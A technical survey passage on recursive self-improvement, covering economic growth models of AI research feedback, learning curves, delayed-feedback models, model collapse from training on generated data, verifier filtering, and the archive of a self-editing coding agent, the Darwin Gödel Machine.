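Lu also shows how a record can reduce the need for outside help. Suppose a hidden rule tests whether the sum of some of a number's last three binary digits is odd. The agent knows the form of the rule but not which digits count, and it can ask a teacher about any number. Once it has recorded the answers for 3 and 5, it can work out the answer for 6 without asking, because adding 3 and 5 in binary (011 and 101) digit by digit, without carrying, gives 6 (110).

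An agent that checks its record for such relations can skip 6 and ask about 1 instead, after which it knows the whole rule. With $d$ digits, it never needs more than $d$ questions. No method that always identifies the rule can guarantee fewer, because there are $2^d$ possible rules and no question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of those remaining. An agent that used its record only to avoid exact repeats might still ask about 6.

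In an experiment with 12 digits, Lu let agents revise the order of their questions over six episodes. After the third episode, Lu changed which inputs were common. All the agents finished with 12 questions, so Lu compared the share of inputs whose answers they could be sure of along the way. After the change, this share averaged 9% for an agent that kept its old order, 45% for one that started its revisions afresh each time and 50% for one that carried its revised order forward. A simple rule that carried nothing over and chose questions from the current sample of inputs reached 53%. It examined the sample inputs 768 times per episode, compared with 49,920 times for the agent that carried its order forward.

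## Growth equations with accumulated experience and delay

The theorems so far describe a single program or searcher. Economists who study a whole research effort ignore individual attempts and write equations for totals, such as the stock of ideas or the number of aircraft built. The totals included in such an equation determine how much of the past it reflects.

### Ideas as a single stock

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a growth equation in which new ideas come from research labour and from the ideas people already have. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Their stock of ideas is algorithmic efficiency $A$, the inverse of the training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a laboratory can train an equally capable model with a third of last year's compute, $A$ has tripled. With research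 labour $L$ and constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$, the stock rises at the rate

$$\dot A = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.5$, the growth rate halves each time $A$ quadruples, unless the laboratory adds researchers. If $\beta$ is negative, growth speeds up even with the same number of researchers, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

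This equation represents the past only through $A$. Suppose two laboratories have the same $A$ and the same number of researchers, and face the same 100 candidate ideas, of which five work. The first laboratory has tested 80 ideas and recorded that all of them failed, so its next experiment has a 5 in 20, or 25%, chance of success. The second has tested none, so its chance is 5%. Failures don't raise $A$, so the equation gives both laboratories the same growth rate.

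The equation allows ideas to become harder to find only as $A$ rises. A laboratory that has found nothing for a year has the same $A$ as a year ago and therefore the same expected growth. Wang's model likewise leaves a program's odds unchanged after a hundred failures.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a larger model with five stocks: algorithmic efficiency, data, and compute for training, for experiments and for running models. Its state contains more information about the past, but none of the stocks is a record of failed experiments.

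### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI adds a second feedback loop to Jones's equation. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help researchers find better algorithms. To measure the strength of the loops, Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Let $\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}$ be the direct response of new ideas to the stock of ideas, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ the response of capability $C$ to that stock, and $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ the response of new ideas to capability. Acceleration sustains itself if

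$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

For example, if the direct response is 0.5 and the loop through capability adds 0.4, a 10% larger stock yields only about 9% more new ideas a year, and the growth rate falls. If the loop adds 0.6 instead, the growth rate rises. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct response alone is well below 1.

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine all research inputs into one measure of effort and rewrite the condition as a product of three factors that must exceed 1:

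- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, which makes this factor 1.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. They measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.
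- The response of research effort to capability is the factor for which they have almost no evidence.

The last factor therefore has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, estimates of the benefit to engineers were not clearly above zero. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would have multiplied productivity by more than nine. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

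Other plausible inputs can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving the rest unchanged raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which is below the 9%. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and a doubling would give only about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds.

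### Learning by doing

An older approach counts experience instead of ideas. According to Geanakoplos's *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright reported in 1936 that the labour hours for the $N$th airframe fall as $N^{-1/3}$. Each doubling of the number built cuts the hours by about 21%, so the eighth airframe takes half as long as the first.

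In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) made productivity depend on experience, which he measured by cumulative investment. Economists at the time treated technological progress as something that happened as the years passed, and Arrow objected that projecting a trend is "basically a confession of ignorance".

Cumulative output includes some history that Jones's stock leaves out, because it rises with every unit, including the bad ones. But it only counts units, so two factories that have each built 500 aircraft have the same experience by this measure, even if only one of them kept notes.

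We can also rewrite Wright's curve without mentioning the past. If the cost is $c = bN^{-1/3}$, each additional unit lowers it by about

$$\frac{c^4}{3b^3},$$

which depends only on the present cost. A process that remembers nothing except its present cost could therefore produce exactly the same curve.

Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Costs that fall over time for other reasons can produce the same pattern. The newsletter What's New Under the Sun gives a hypothetical example in which the cost of solar panels falls by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to experience. If cumulative production also doubles every two years, each doubling will coincide with a 20% fall in cost, and the data will fit a learning curve perfectly even though nobody has learned anything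 from production.

### Independent draws that look like learning

Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) showed that random search can also produce a learning curve. In his model, a manufacturer draws techniques at random from a fixed population, tries them one at a time, and keeps a new one only if it is cheaper than the current one.

Suppose the costs of the techniques are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After $t$ tries, the manufacturer uses the cheapest of $t$ independent draws, and its average cost is

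$$\frac{1}{t+1}.$$

This is because the $t$ draws act like random cuts in a stick of length 1, making $t+1$ pieces with the same average length. The first piece runs from zero to the lowest cost, so the lowest cost averages $1/(t+1)$, which is 0.1 after 9 draws and 0.01 after 99.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) explain the shape of the curve in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. At a cost of $c$, the next draw is cheaper with probability $c$, and a cheaper draw halves the cost on average. The expected reduction per draw is therefore $c^2/2$. Each success cuts the cost by the same proportion on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls.

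In this version the cost halves with each doubling of the number of tries, much faster than in Wright's data. McNerney and colleagues get a slower decline by making the parts of a technology depend on one another. Suppose that changing one part changes the costs of three parts, and that the manufacturer keeps the change only if their total cost falls. If the present total is $C$, with $C$ no greater than 1, the three new random costs total less than $C$ with probability $C^3/6$, or one try in 222 when $C = 0.3$ and one in about 1,800 when $C = 0.15$. The typical reduction is also proportional to $C$, so the expected reduction per try is proportional to $C^4$, as in the formula for Wright's curve. Each doubling of the number of tries then cuts the cost by about 20%, a typical figure for real technologies.

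In Muth's model, the manufacturer keeps no list of failed techniques and never gets better at choosing what to try. A learning curve therefore does not prove that a producer remembers anything more than the best technique it has found so far. The model also accounts for features of real data that a simple power law misses: progress is irregular, starts more slowly than the later curve would suggest, and eventually stops. It stops because a fixed population of techniques has a best member.

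### Counting new bests

We can also count how often such a search improves. Each of the first $n$ draws is equally likely to be the best of them, so the $n$th draw is a new best with probability $1/n$. Counting the first draw, the expected number of new bests is

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n.$$

This comes to about 7.5 new bests in 1,000 draws and 9.8 in 10,000, so the last 9,000 draws add only 2.3. These figures hold for any spread of costs, as long as no two candidates tie. Later draws are as likely to be good as the first, but they have to beat a better existing candidate. Someone who saw only the accepted changes might therefore think the searcher was running out of ideas.

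We can use the count of new bests to test whether draws are independent. For 1,000 independent draws, its standard deviation is about 2.4, so 20 new bests would be strong evidence that the later draws were better than the earlier ones. But they could be better without any memory of failures. The OneMax hill-climber finds about 500 new bests in roughly 6,800 queries, while independent draws would find at most about 9. It stores only its current string and does better because it starts each proposal from that string.

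Draws can also improve when someone changes the distribution they come from. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, treat applied research as searching a given distribution and basic research as shifting that distribution. If both continue at a constant rate, technology eventually improves as fast as basic knowledge does, and the amount of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind. Recursive self-improvement would combine the two kinds of research, since a program found by search would also shift the distribution for the next search.

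### How much a searcher must remember to keep its best work

Muth's manufacturer never loses its best technique. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) modeled people who can forget theirs. An attempt, such as a grant application, has many parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1. For each part, the applicant finds the best version from the last $k$ attempts. If its quality is $x^*$, the applicant writes a new version of random quality with probability $(1-x^*)^\alpha$. Otherwise, the applicant reuses the old version, which takes no time, unlike writing a new one.

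With no remembered attempts ($k = 0$), the applications never improve. With unlimited memory, the time spent on the $n$th attempt falls as $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, a power law like Wright's. Yin and colleagues found that nearly all the change in the long-run rate of improvement happens between $k = 1/\alpha$ and $k = 1/\alpha + 1$. If $\alpha = 0.4$, this range is 2.5 to 3.5, so an applicant who remembers one or two attempts soon stops improving, while one who remembers four improves at the same long-run rate as one who remembers everything.

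A rough calculation shows why remembering a few attempts can be enough. Suppose a part has quality 0.99. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the applicant rewrites it about 16% of the time, nearly always for the worse. The good version disappears from memory only after $k$ rewrites in a row, which happens about once in 40 attempts for $k = 2$ and once in 1,600 for $k = 4$. A better version appears about once in 630 attempts, so an applicant who remembers four attempts will usually improve the part before losing it.

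Memory in this model preserves good work, which is also the purpose of the keep-only-if-better rule. The details of bad versions don't affect later choices, so the result doesn't mean that a short list of failures is as useful as a complete one.

Yin and colleagues compared the model with data on grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, on startup companies, and on attacks by terrorist organisations. The time between failures shrank roughly as a power of the number of failures among those who eventually succeeded, but showed no such trend among the others. The two groups performed about equally well on their first attempt, but the timing of their attempts already differed by the second. This fits a threshold in memory, but the data don't show how many past attempts anyone drew on. Lasting differences between people that don't affect their first attempt could produce the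 same split.

The aircraft production data in *Learning and Forgetting* contradict the simple prediction that a firm's unit cost must fall as its cumulative output rises. They support a model in which experience depreciates over time and only partly carries over from one generation of an aircraft to the next.

Suppose a factory loses 10% of its experience each month and builds five aircraft a month. Its experience levels off at the equivalent of 50 aircraft, and its costs stop falling. If production then halves, its experience declines towards 25, and the hours per aircraft rise by up to 26% with Wright's exponent. Muth's model can't produce this rise, because the best technique always remains available. A rise in cost after a slump is therefore better evidence about memory than a fall during a boom, provided we can rule out other causes, such as fixed costs spread over fewer aircraft.

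### Burtsev's delayed equation

The past can also matter through delay, as in Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Its main equation is

$$\dot x(t) = r(t)\, f[x(t)]\, e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau),\,t)}.$$

The terms are as follows:

- $x(t)$ is the research capability of AI at time $t$. It is the logarithm of how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, so a rise of 1 divides the cost by about 2.7.
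- $r(t)$ is the baseline productivity of research, which rises with more researchers, money or compute.
- $f[x(t)]$ is how productive direct research is at the present level of capability. It falls as the easier improvements run out, and $\sigma$ is the proportional rate of this fall per unit of $x$.
- $\tau$ is the delay between an improvement in capability and its effect on research.
- $\Phi$ describes how much AI helps research. It depends on capability at time $t-\tau$, because a new system needs training, testing and deployment before researchers can use it. Its slope is $\chi a$, where $a$ is the boost to research that one more unit of capability could give, and $\chi$ is the fraction of this boost that survives the development process.

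Suppose an unexpected discovery puts the research effort slightly ahead of its usual path. Research is harder at the new level, so the lead $\xi$ tends to shrink. After the delay, the lead also makes AI more helpful, so it tends to grow. If $v$ is the current speed of progress, a small lead obeys

$$\dot\xi(t) = -v\sigma\,\xi(t) + v\chi a\,\xi(t-\tau).$$

Burtsev calls the ratio of the two effects the recursive reproduction number,

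$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

A lead grows if $R > 1$ and dies away if $R < 1$. The delay $\tau$ doesn't change this threshold, because at $R = 1$ a constant lead maintains itself, having been the same size a time $\tau$ ago as it is now.

### How much the delay slows growth

The delay does change how fast a lead grows. Substituting $\xi = e^{\lambda t}$ gives an equation for the growth rate $\lambda$:

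$$\lambda + v\sigma = R\,v\sigma\,e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

With $R = 1.5$, $v\sigma = 4$ a year and a delay of half a year, the equation becomes $\lambda + 4 = 6e^{-\lambda/2}$, which gives a growth rate of about 0.55 a year. Without the delay, the rate would be $6 - 4 = 2$ a year. The delay therefore lengthens the lead's doubling time from about four months to about 15. The effect is this large because the increasing difficulty of research depends on the present lead, while the help from AI depends on the smaller lead of six months ago.

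The table shows what happens if the laboratory speeds up its research or shortens the delay, with $R$ fixed at 1.5.

| $v\sigma$ (per year) | Delay (years) | Growth rate of the lead (per year) | Growth rate with no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| unlimited | 0.5 | 0.81 | unlimited |

Halving the delay helps more than any increase in research speed. When research is very fast, each trip around the feedback loop multiplies the lead by $R$ and takes time $\tau$, so the growth rate approaches

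$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}.$$

Here the lead grows by a factor of at most 1.5 every half-year, or 2.25 a year. Extra compute or staff can't raise this limit unless they also shorten the delay.

Nobody has measured the quantities that determine $R$. Burtsev chose the half-year delay as a plausible value for his scenarios, and he also assumes the values of $a$, $\chi$ and $\sigma$.

### Why present capability is not enough

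Suppose two laboratories both have capability 1 today. The first reached that level half a year ago, when the second was at 0.6. If $\chi a = 1.5$ and everything else is equal, the first is now improving $e^{1.5 \times 0.4} \approx 1.8$ times as fast, because the second's latest gains haven't yet reached its researchers. The state therefore has to include the recent path of capability.

A delay can determine whether a model predicts infinite growth. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025), growth in capability depends only on present capability and resources. If capability $I$ grows at least as fast as $aI^p$, where $a$ is a positive constant and $p$ is greater than 1, it becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if $\dot I = 0.1\,I^2$ and $I$ starts at 1, then $I = 1/(1-0.1t)$, which becomes infinite after ten years.

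Now suppose growth depends on capability half a year earlier, so that $\dot I(t) = 0.1\,I(t-0.5)^2$. During each half-year, the growth rate depends only on capability levels from the previous half-year. Those levels are finite, so capability is still finite at the end of the period, and the same argument applies to the next one. Capability therefore never becomes infinite, although it eventually grows faster than any exponential. This argument requires all the feedback to pass through the delay.

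These delayed equations include past levels of capability but no record of which experiments were tried or what they showed. If every experiment fails for six months, capability stays level, and the equations predict the same future growth as if nobody had run the experiments.

### Laboratories' measures of research automation

Cunningham and colleagues collect some of the measures that AI laboratories published in 2026 of how much AI contributes to their own research. Besides the fourfold gain its staff reported, Anthropic found that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers did 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going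 to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

These figures show that laboratories use AI much more in research than they did a year or two ago, but not that research has sped up by the same factors. Lines of code measure volume rather than value, a share of compute measures an input to research, and staff may overestimate their own gains. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

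It is also impossible to tell from the totals how much of a gain comes from memory. Over the same period laboratories got better models and more compute, and any improvement in how their systems store and reuse past results would appear in the same figures. The calculation that gave 9% a point counts the whole gain in productivity as an effect of higher model capability, even if some of it came from notes that agents kept between sessions.

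Even a complete breakdown might not give memory a fixed share, because a better model may make better use of a record. Suppose a laboratory's output, relative to its starting point, depends on its model and its record like this:

| | No record | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 1 |
| New model | 2 | 4 |

A laboratory that adopts both the new model and the record quadruples its output. The new model doubles output on its own, and the record doubles it again, although the record adds nothing with the old model. Output would also quadruple if the record were useless and the new model alone were four times as productive as the old one. Telling these cases apart requires running the system with and without its record while holding the model and compute fixed, then repeating the comparison when the model changes.

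## Models trained on their predecessors' output: replacing or keeping old data

A system can also carry its history in its training data. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model on human writing, then uses each model to generate text for training the next. If the laboratory deletes the old text each time, every later model is trained only on its immediate predecessor's output. If it adds the new text to the old, every later model is trained on everything produced so far, including the original human writing. Researchers call the first approach replacing data and the second accumulating it.

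Experimenters can run the same system twice, once replacing the old data and once keeping it, which nobody can do with a whole research effort. The comparison covers only memory that reaches a model through training, not notes that a model with fixed weights reads as it works. A generation is one round of generating data and training the next model. The experimenters don't check whether the new model is better, so a worse one can replace the old one.

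### Replacing the data

Statisticians knew about part of the problem by 2020. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) recounts Awan and Cai's result that an estimate made from a fitted model's output typically has twice the variance of one made from the real data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint and published a later version in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare events disappear from a model's output in early collapse, and by late collapse the output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

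A model that only reproduces word frequencies illustrates how rare events disappear. If it is trained on a corpus of 1,000 words and generates another of the same size, a word that occurred once has about a 37% chance of being absent from the new corpus. In that case the next model gives it probability zero, and it never comes back. A word that occurred ten times has only about one chance in 23,000 of vanishing in the first generation, but its frequency drifts, so it may become rare later. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus.

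Shumailov and colleagues treat this process as a Markov chain whose state is the current corpus. The chain stops changing only when every word in the corpus is the same, so it eventually ends there. The chance that a particular word is the last one left equals its share of the original corpus. Similarly, they prove that when the data are numbers from a normal distribution and the sample size is fixed, the estimated variance eventually falls to zero. Suresh and colleagues find that this takes roughly as many generations as there are samples per generation, so larger samples only delay the collapse.

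Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on generated text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The model trained on real text scored 34. Later models scored 20 to 28 points worse when they kept none of the original text, but only slightly worse when they mixed in a random 10% of it at every generation. They also trained the second set of models for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the old text may not account for the whole difference.

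### Where π²/6 comes from

If the old words stay in the corpus, none can disappear. When the model generates one word at a time and each new word is added to the corpus, the process is a Pólya urn with words in place of colours. Each word's share of the corpus therefore settles at a random level above zero.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) used linear regression to work out the effect of keeping old data. The first model estimates $d$ coefficients from $T$ noisy measurements. It then generates $T$ new measurements at the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the next model learns from those. Let $w^*$ be the true coefficients and $\hat w_n$ the $n$th model's estimate. Let $e_i$ be the error that the noise in the $i$th batch would add to a fit of that batch alone.

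If each batch replaces the last, the errors pile up:

$$\hat w_n = w^* + e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n.$$

The errors are independent and equally large on average, so the expected squared error is $n$ times that of the first model. Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this.

Now suppose the laboratory keeps every batch. The first $i-1$ batches together give the estimate $\hat w_{i-1}$, and the new batch alone would give $\hat w_{i-1} + e_i$. Since all the batches have the same inputs, fitting them together amounts to averaging their separate estimates:

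$$\hat w_i = \frac{(i-1)\,\hat w_{i-1} + (\hat w_{i-1} + e_i)}{i} = \hat w_{i-1} + \frac{e_i}{i}.$$

The new noise counts for only $1/i$ as much, because the new batch is only $1/i$ of the data. Squaring turns $1/i$ into $1/i^2$, so the test error, not counting the noise in the test data themselves, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\left(1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac1{n^2}\right) < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

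The factor in front is the first model's error. The sum never reaches $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations there are.

The tenth model's error is 10 times the first model's if the laboratory replaces the old data at each generation, and 1.55 times if it keeps them. With 100 measurements and nine coefficients, the first model's error is a tenth of the noise variance. The tenth model's error is then equal to the noise variance if old data are replaced, but less than a sixth of it if they are kept. When the laboratory keeps old data, nine tenths of the tenth model's training data are synthetic, and this share continues to rise towards 100% in later generations.

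The formula also shows that the present estimate and the number of generations so far determine the probability distribution of the next estimate, so together they form an augmented state. A learner could delete all the old data, fit the new batch, and move its old estimate $1/i$ of the way toward the new fit. The result would be exactly the same as fitting all the data together. This shortcut works because the model is linear and the inputs never change.

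### Is it only a matter of size?

One objection is that keeping all the old data also enlarges the training set. By the tenth generation it is ten times its original size, and more data usually reduce error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this with a third regime. Each model still learns only from its predecessor's output, but the predecessor generates enough data to match the size of the accumulated set. In the regression, the $i$th generation adds $1/i$ of the first model's error instead of $1/i^2$. After ten generations, the total is 2.93 times the first model's error, so larger sets account for most of the reduction in error by then. But the total still grows without limit, because $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ does.

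They ran the same comparison on language models with 9 to 126 million parameters, which was small even for 2024. The "real" data were TinyStories, simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the smallest model, the loss on test stories (lower is better) started at 1.82. By the fourth generation it was 2.39 with replaced data, 2.18 with larger replaced sets, and 1.74 with accumulated data. Using larger replaced sets closed about a third of the gap between replacing and accumulating, whereas in the regression it had closed about three quarters at the same point. By the tenth generation, the loss with replaced data had reached 2.91. When the models generated less varied text, it reached 9.85.

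The small fall in loss from 1.82 to 1.74 may come from extra training rather than from anything new the models learned from their own stories. They made only one pass over their training data, so a larger set also meant more training. In runs with a fifth of the stories, accumulating data lowered the loss from 2.56 for the first model to 2.28 by the fourth generation. Three passes over the original stories alone lowered it to 1.99.

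Accumulation protected some systems less well. In an experiment with generated faces, the test error still rose, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The faces also became less varied, and details such as glasses stopped appearing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded. Shumailov and colleagues count the loss of rare details as early collapse, so a system with bounded error can still collapse by their definition. Because the experiments are finite, researchers can also disagree about whether the error is bounded. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from an earlier experiment that keeping a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same curve as levelling off.

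### A fixed training budget

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used as evidence of collapse. These included fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. In all three, replacing the data caused collapse and accumulating them prevented it. For a normal distribution with $n$ samples per generation, they prove that the expected variance under accumulation tends to

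$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

times the original variance. That is about 84% for ten samples and 98% for 100.

They then removed the advantage of size in a different way, by letting the pool of data grow but training each model on a random sample of constant size from it. This is closer to the situation of a laboratory whose computing budget grows more slowly than the supply of generated text. In five settings, the loss was between those of the other two regimes. The abstract describes a gradual decline in performance, while the results section says that the loss typically levels off.

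A rough calculation for the simplest case, estimating a single average, suggests how both descriptions can fit. Training a model on a sample of the pool instead of the whole pool adds at most one unit of error, where a unit is the first model's error. Most of this added error doesn't carry over to the next model, because that model draws a new sample. It affects the pool only through the batch the model generates, and each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. The total error therefore keeps rising, but ever more slowly, towards about 2.9 units.

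The table gives the error of the $n$th model in these units.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with larger sets | Keep everything | Keep everything, train on a fixed-size sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 2.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 2.90 |
| no limit | infinite | infinite | 1.64 | 2.93 |

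Keeping all the old data is not always best. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters on different mixtures of real and generated examples. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 generated ones improved the result. With more real examples, adding generated ones almost always made it worse. Some sets of only real examples beat mixtures that contained ten times as many real examples along with generated ones. A laboratory that can tell human data from generated data may therefore do better by keeping the human data and discarding much of the generated data.

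### Filtering by a verifier

Laboratories usually filter generated data before training on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued that verification allows models to keep benefiting from training on generated data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) worked out what happens when the verifier is imperfect.

They again use linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate $\theta_c$ of the true coefficients, but it only answers yes or no. It accepts a generated measurement $y$ at input $x$ if

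$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\,\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c,$$

where a smaller $r$ makes the filter stricter and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. Outputs that fit the verifier's estimate are more likely to pass, so training on the accepted ones pulls the next model towards $\theta_c$. Each model learns only from its predecessor's filtered output, and the process is Markov:

$$\hat\theta^{k+1} = F(\hat\theta^k) + \text{noise}.$$

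Without a verifier, $F$ leaves the estimate unchanged and only the noise moves it, whereas with a verifier $F$ shrinks the distance to $\theta_c$ by at least a fixed proportion each time. If the number of accepted samples per generation grows without limit, the noise fades and the models converge to the verifier's estimate. With a perfect verifier, they would therefore converge to the true value, even though the laboratory has thrown away all the original data.

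With an imperfect verifier, early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and the first model's estimate is 10.8. If each generation halves the distance to 9 and we ignore the noise, the next estimates are 9.9, 9.45, 9.23 and 9.11. The error falls from 0.8 in the first model to 0.1 in the second, then rises to 0.89 by the fifth and continues towards 1. A stricter filter makes the models converge faster, but to the same value.

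Yi and colleagues saw early gains and then a plateau in two experiments with neural networks. In one, an image generator started with 500 real images of handwritten digits and retrained 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. It reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images. Retraining without the filter severely degraded the output. However, the verifier had been trained on the 60,000 images, so the generator got information from them indirectly. With verifiers trained on fewer images, progress stopped early or reversed.

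The other experiment used a small language model that summarised news articles. When the verifier kept the summaries that best matched human-written ones, the model's scores rose and then levelled off. Without the verifier, they stayed close to their starting level for 15 rounds, so replacing the data doesn't always cause a visible decline, at least over that many rounds. This may be because the articles were always real and only the summaries were synthetic.

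A filter can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues note that their image verifier more often rejected the kinds of digits that were harder to generate. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection can speed up collapse.

### Avoiding decline and making progress

By 2026, researchers had largely stopped assuming that training on generated data always causes collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* lists three conditions that affect whether training stays stable: how good the first model is, how much real data the laboratory keeps, and how the training set grows. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds, in a theoretical model, that generations of learners can settle on a stable, structured set of data, but it leaves nonlinear networks for later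 work.

The safe proportion of generated data varies widely with the method used to generate it. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that learn multi-step tasks from rewards, using three methods of generating extra data. As the proportion of generated data rose, success eventually fell 5% below the level reached with real data alone. This happened at 9.4 generated examples per real one with the best method and at 1.4 with the worst. The faster a method's output drifted from the real data, the sooner performance fell.

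These results mainly concern avoiding decline. In the regression without a verifier, no later model is better on average than the first, whichever data the laboratory keeps. If every generation instead added the same amount of fresh human data, the error in estimating an average would fall to a tenth of its starting value after ten generations. Kazdan and colleagues found that generated data can still help a model make better use of a small real data set. However, unfiltered output adds no new observations of the world. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) goes further and defines forgetting as any change in a model's predictions that comes from training on its own output.

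*When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) found a practical version of the same limit. For a fixed number of training examples in physics and mathematics, adding a new real question generally helped more than adding another generated answer to an old one.

A self-improving system that trains on its own output needs another source of information, such as new observations, a verifier, or tests of the changes it proposes. If the system had an accurate test, keeping a new model only if it is better would prevent a decline, since the system could keep the first model. A record of failed attempts differs from a store of unfiltered text because each entry can include a test result, which adds information that the system's own output did not contain.

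## Experiments that remove the archive of earlier versions

A system that accepts only improvements needs to store only one version of itself. Several recent coding agents store every working version, including those that score worse than their parents, because a weaker version can have better descendants.

Suppose an improvement takes two edits. One adds a tool for running tests, which lowers the score at first because the agent has no instructions for when to use it. The other adds those instructions and raises the score above where it started. If each edit has a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in a proposal, a system that keeps only improvements must make both at once, which takes 400 generations on average. A system that also stores lower-scoring versions can make the edits one at a time. It adds the tool after 20 generations on average. If it then modifies that version in one generation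 out of five, it takes another 100 on average to add the instructions, for a total of 120.

Storing the weaker version isn't enough if the system rarely goes back to it. If the archive held 50 versions and the system were equally likely to pick each one, finding the other edit would take 1,000 generations. In this example the archive saves time only if the system returns to the right version more often than once in 19 generations.

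An archive of earlier versions preserves variety and lets the system return to a previous version. Both can help even an improver that never reads its own history, so an experiment that deletes the archive removes these two functions along with the memory.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In May 2025 a group at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI released a self-improving coding agent with an archive. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that a Gödel machine requires with tests on coding tasks. Their system starts from a single agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights and some Python code that lets it run commands and edit files. Each generation has five steps:

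1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks and, if it does well enough, on 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the best agents get a further 140.
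5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of tasks an agent solves and $n$ the number of its children that can still edit code. The system picks each parent with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

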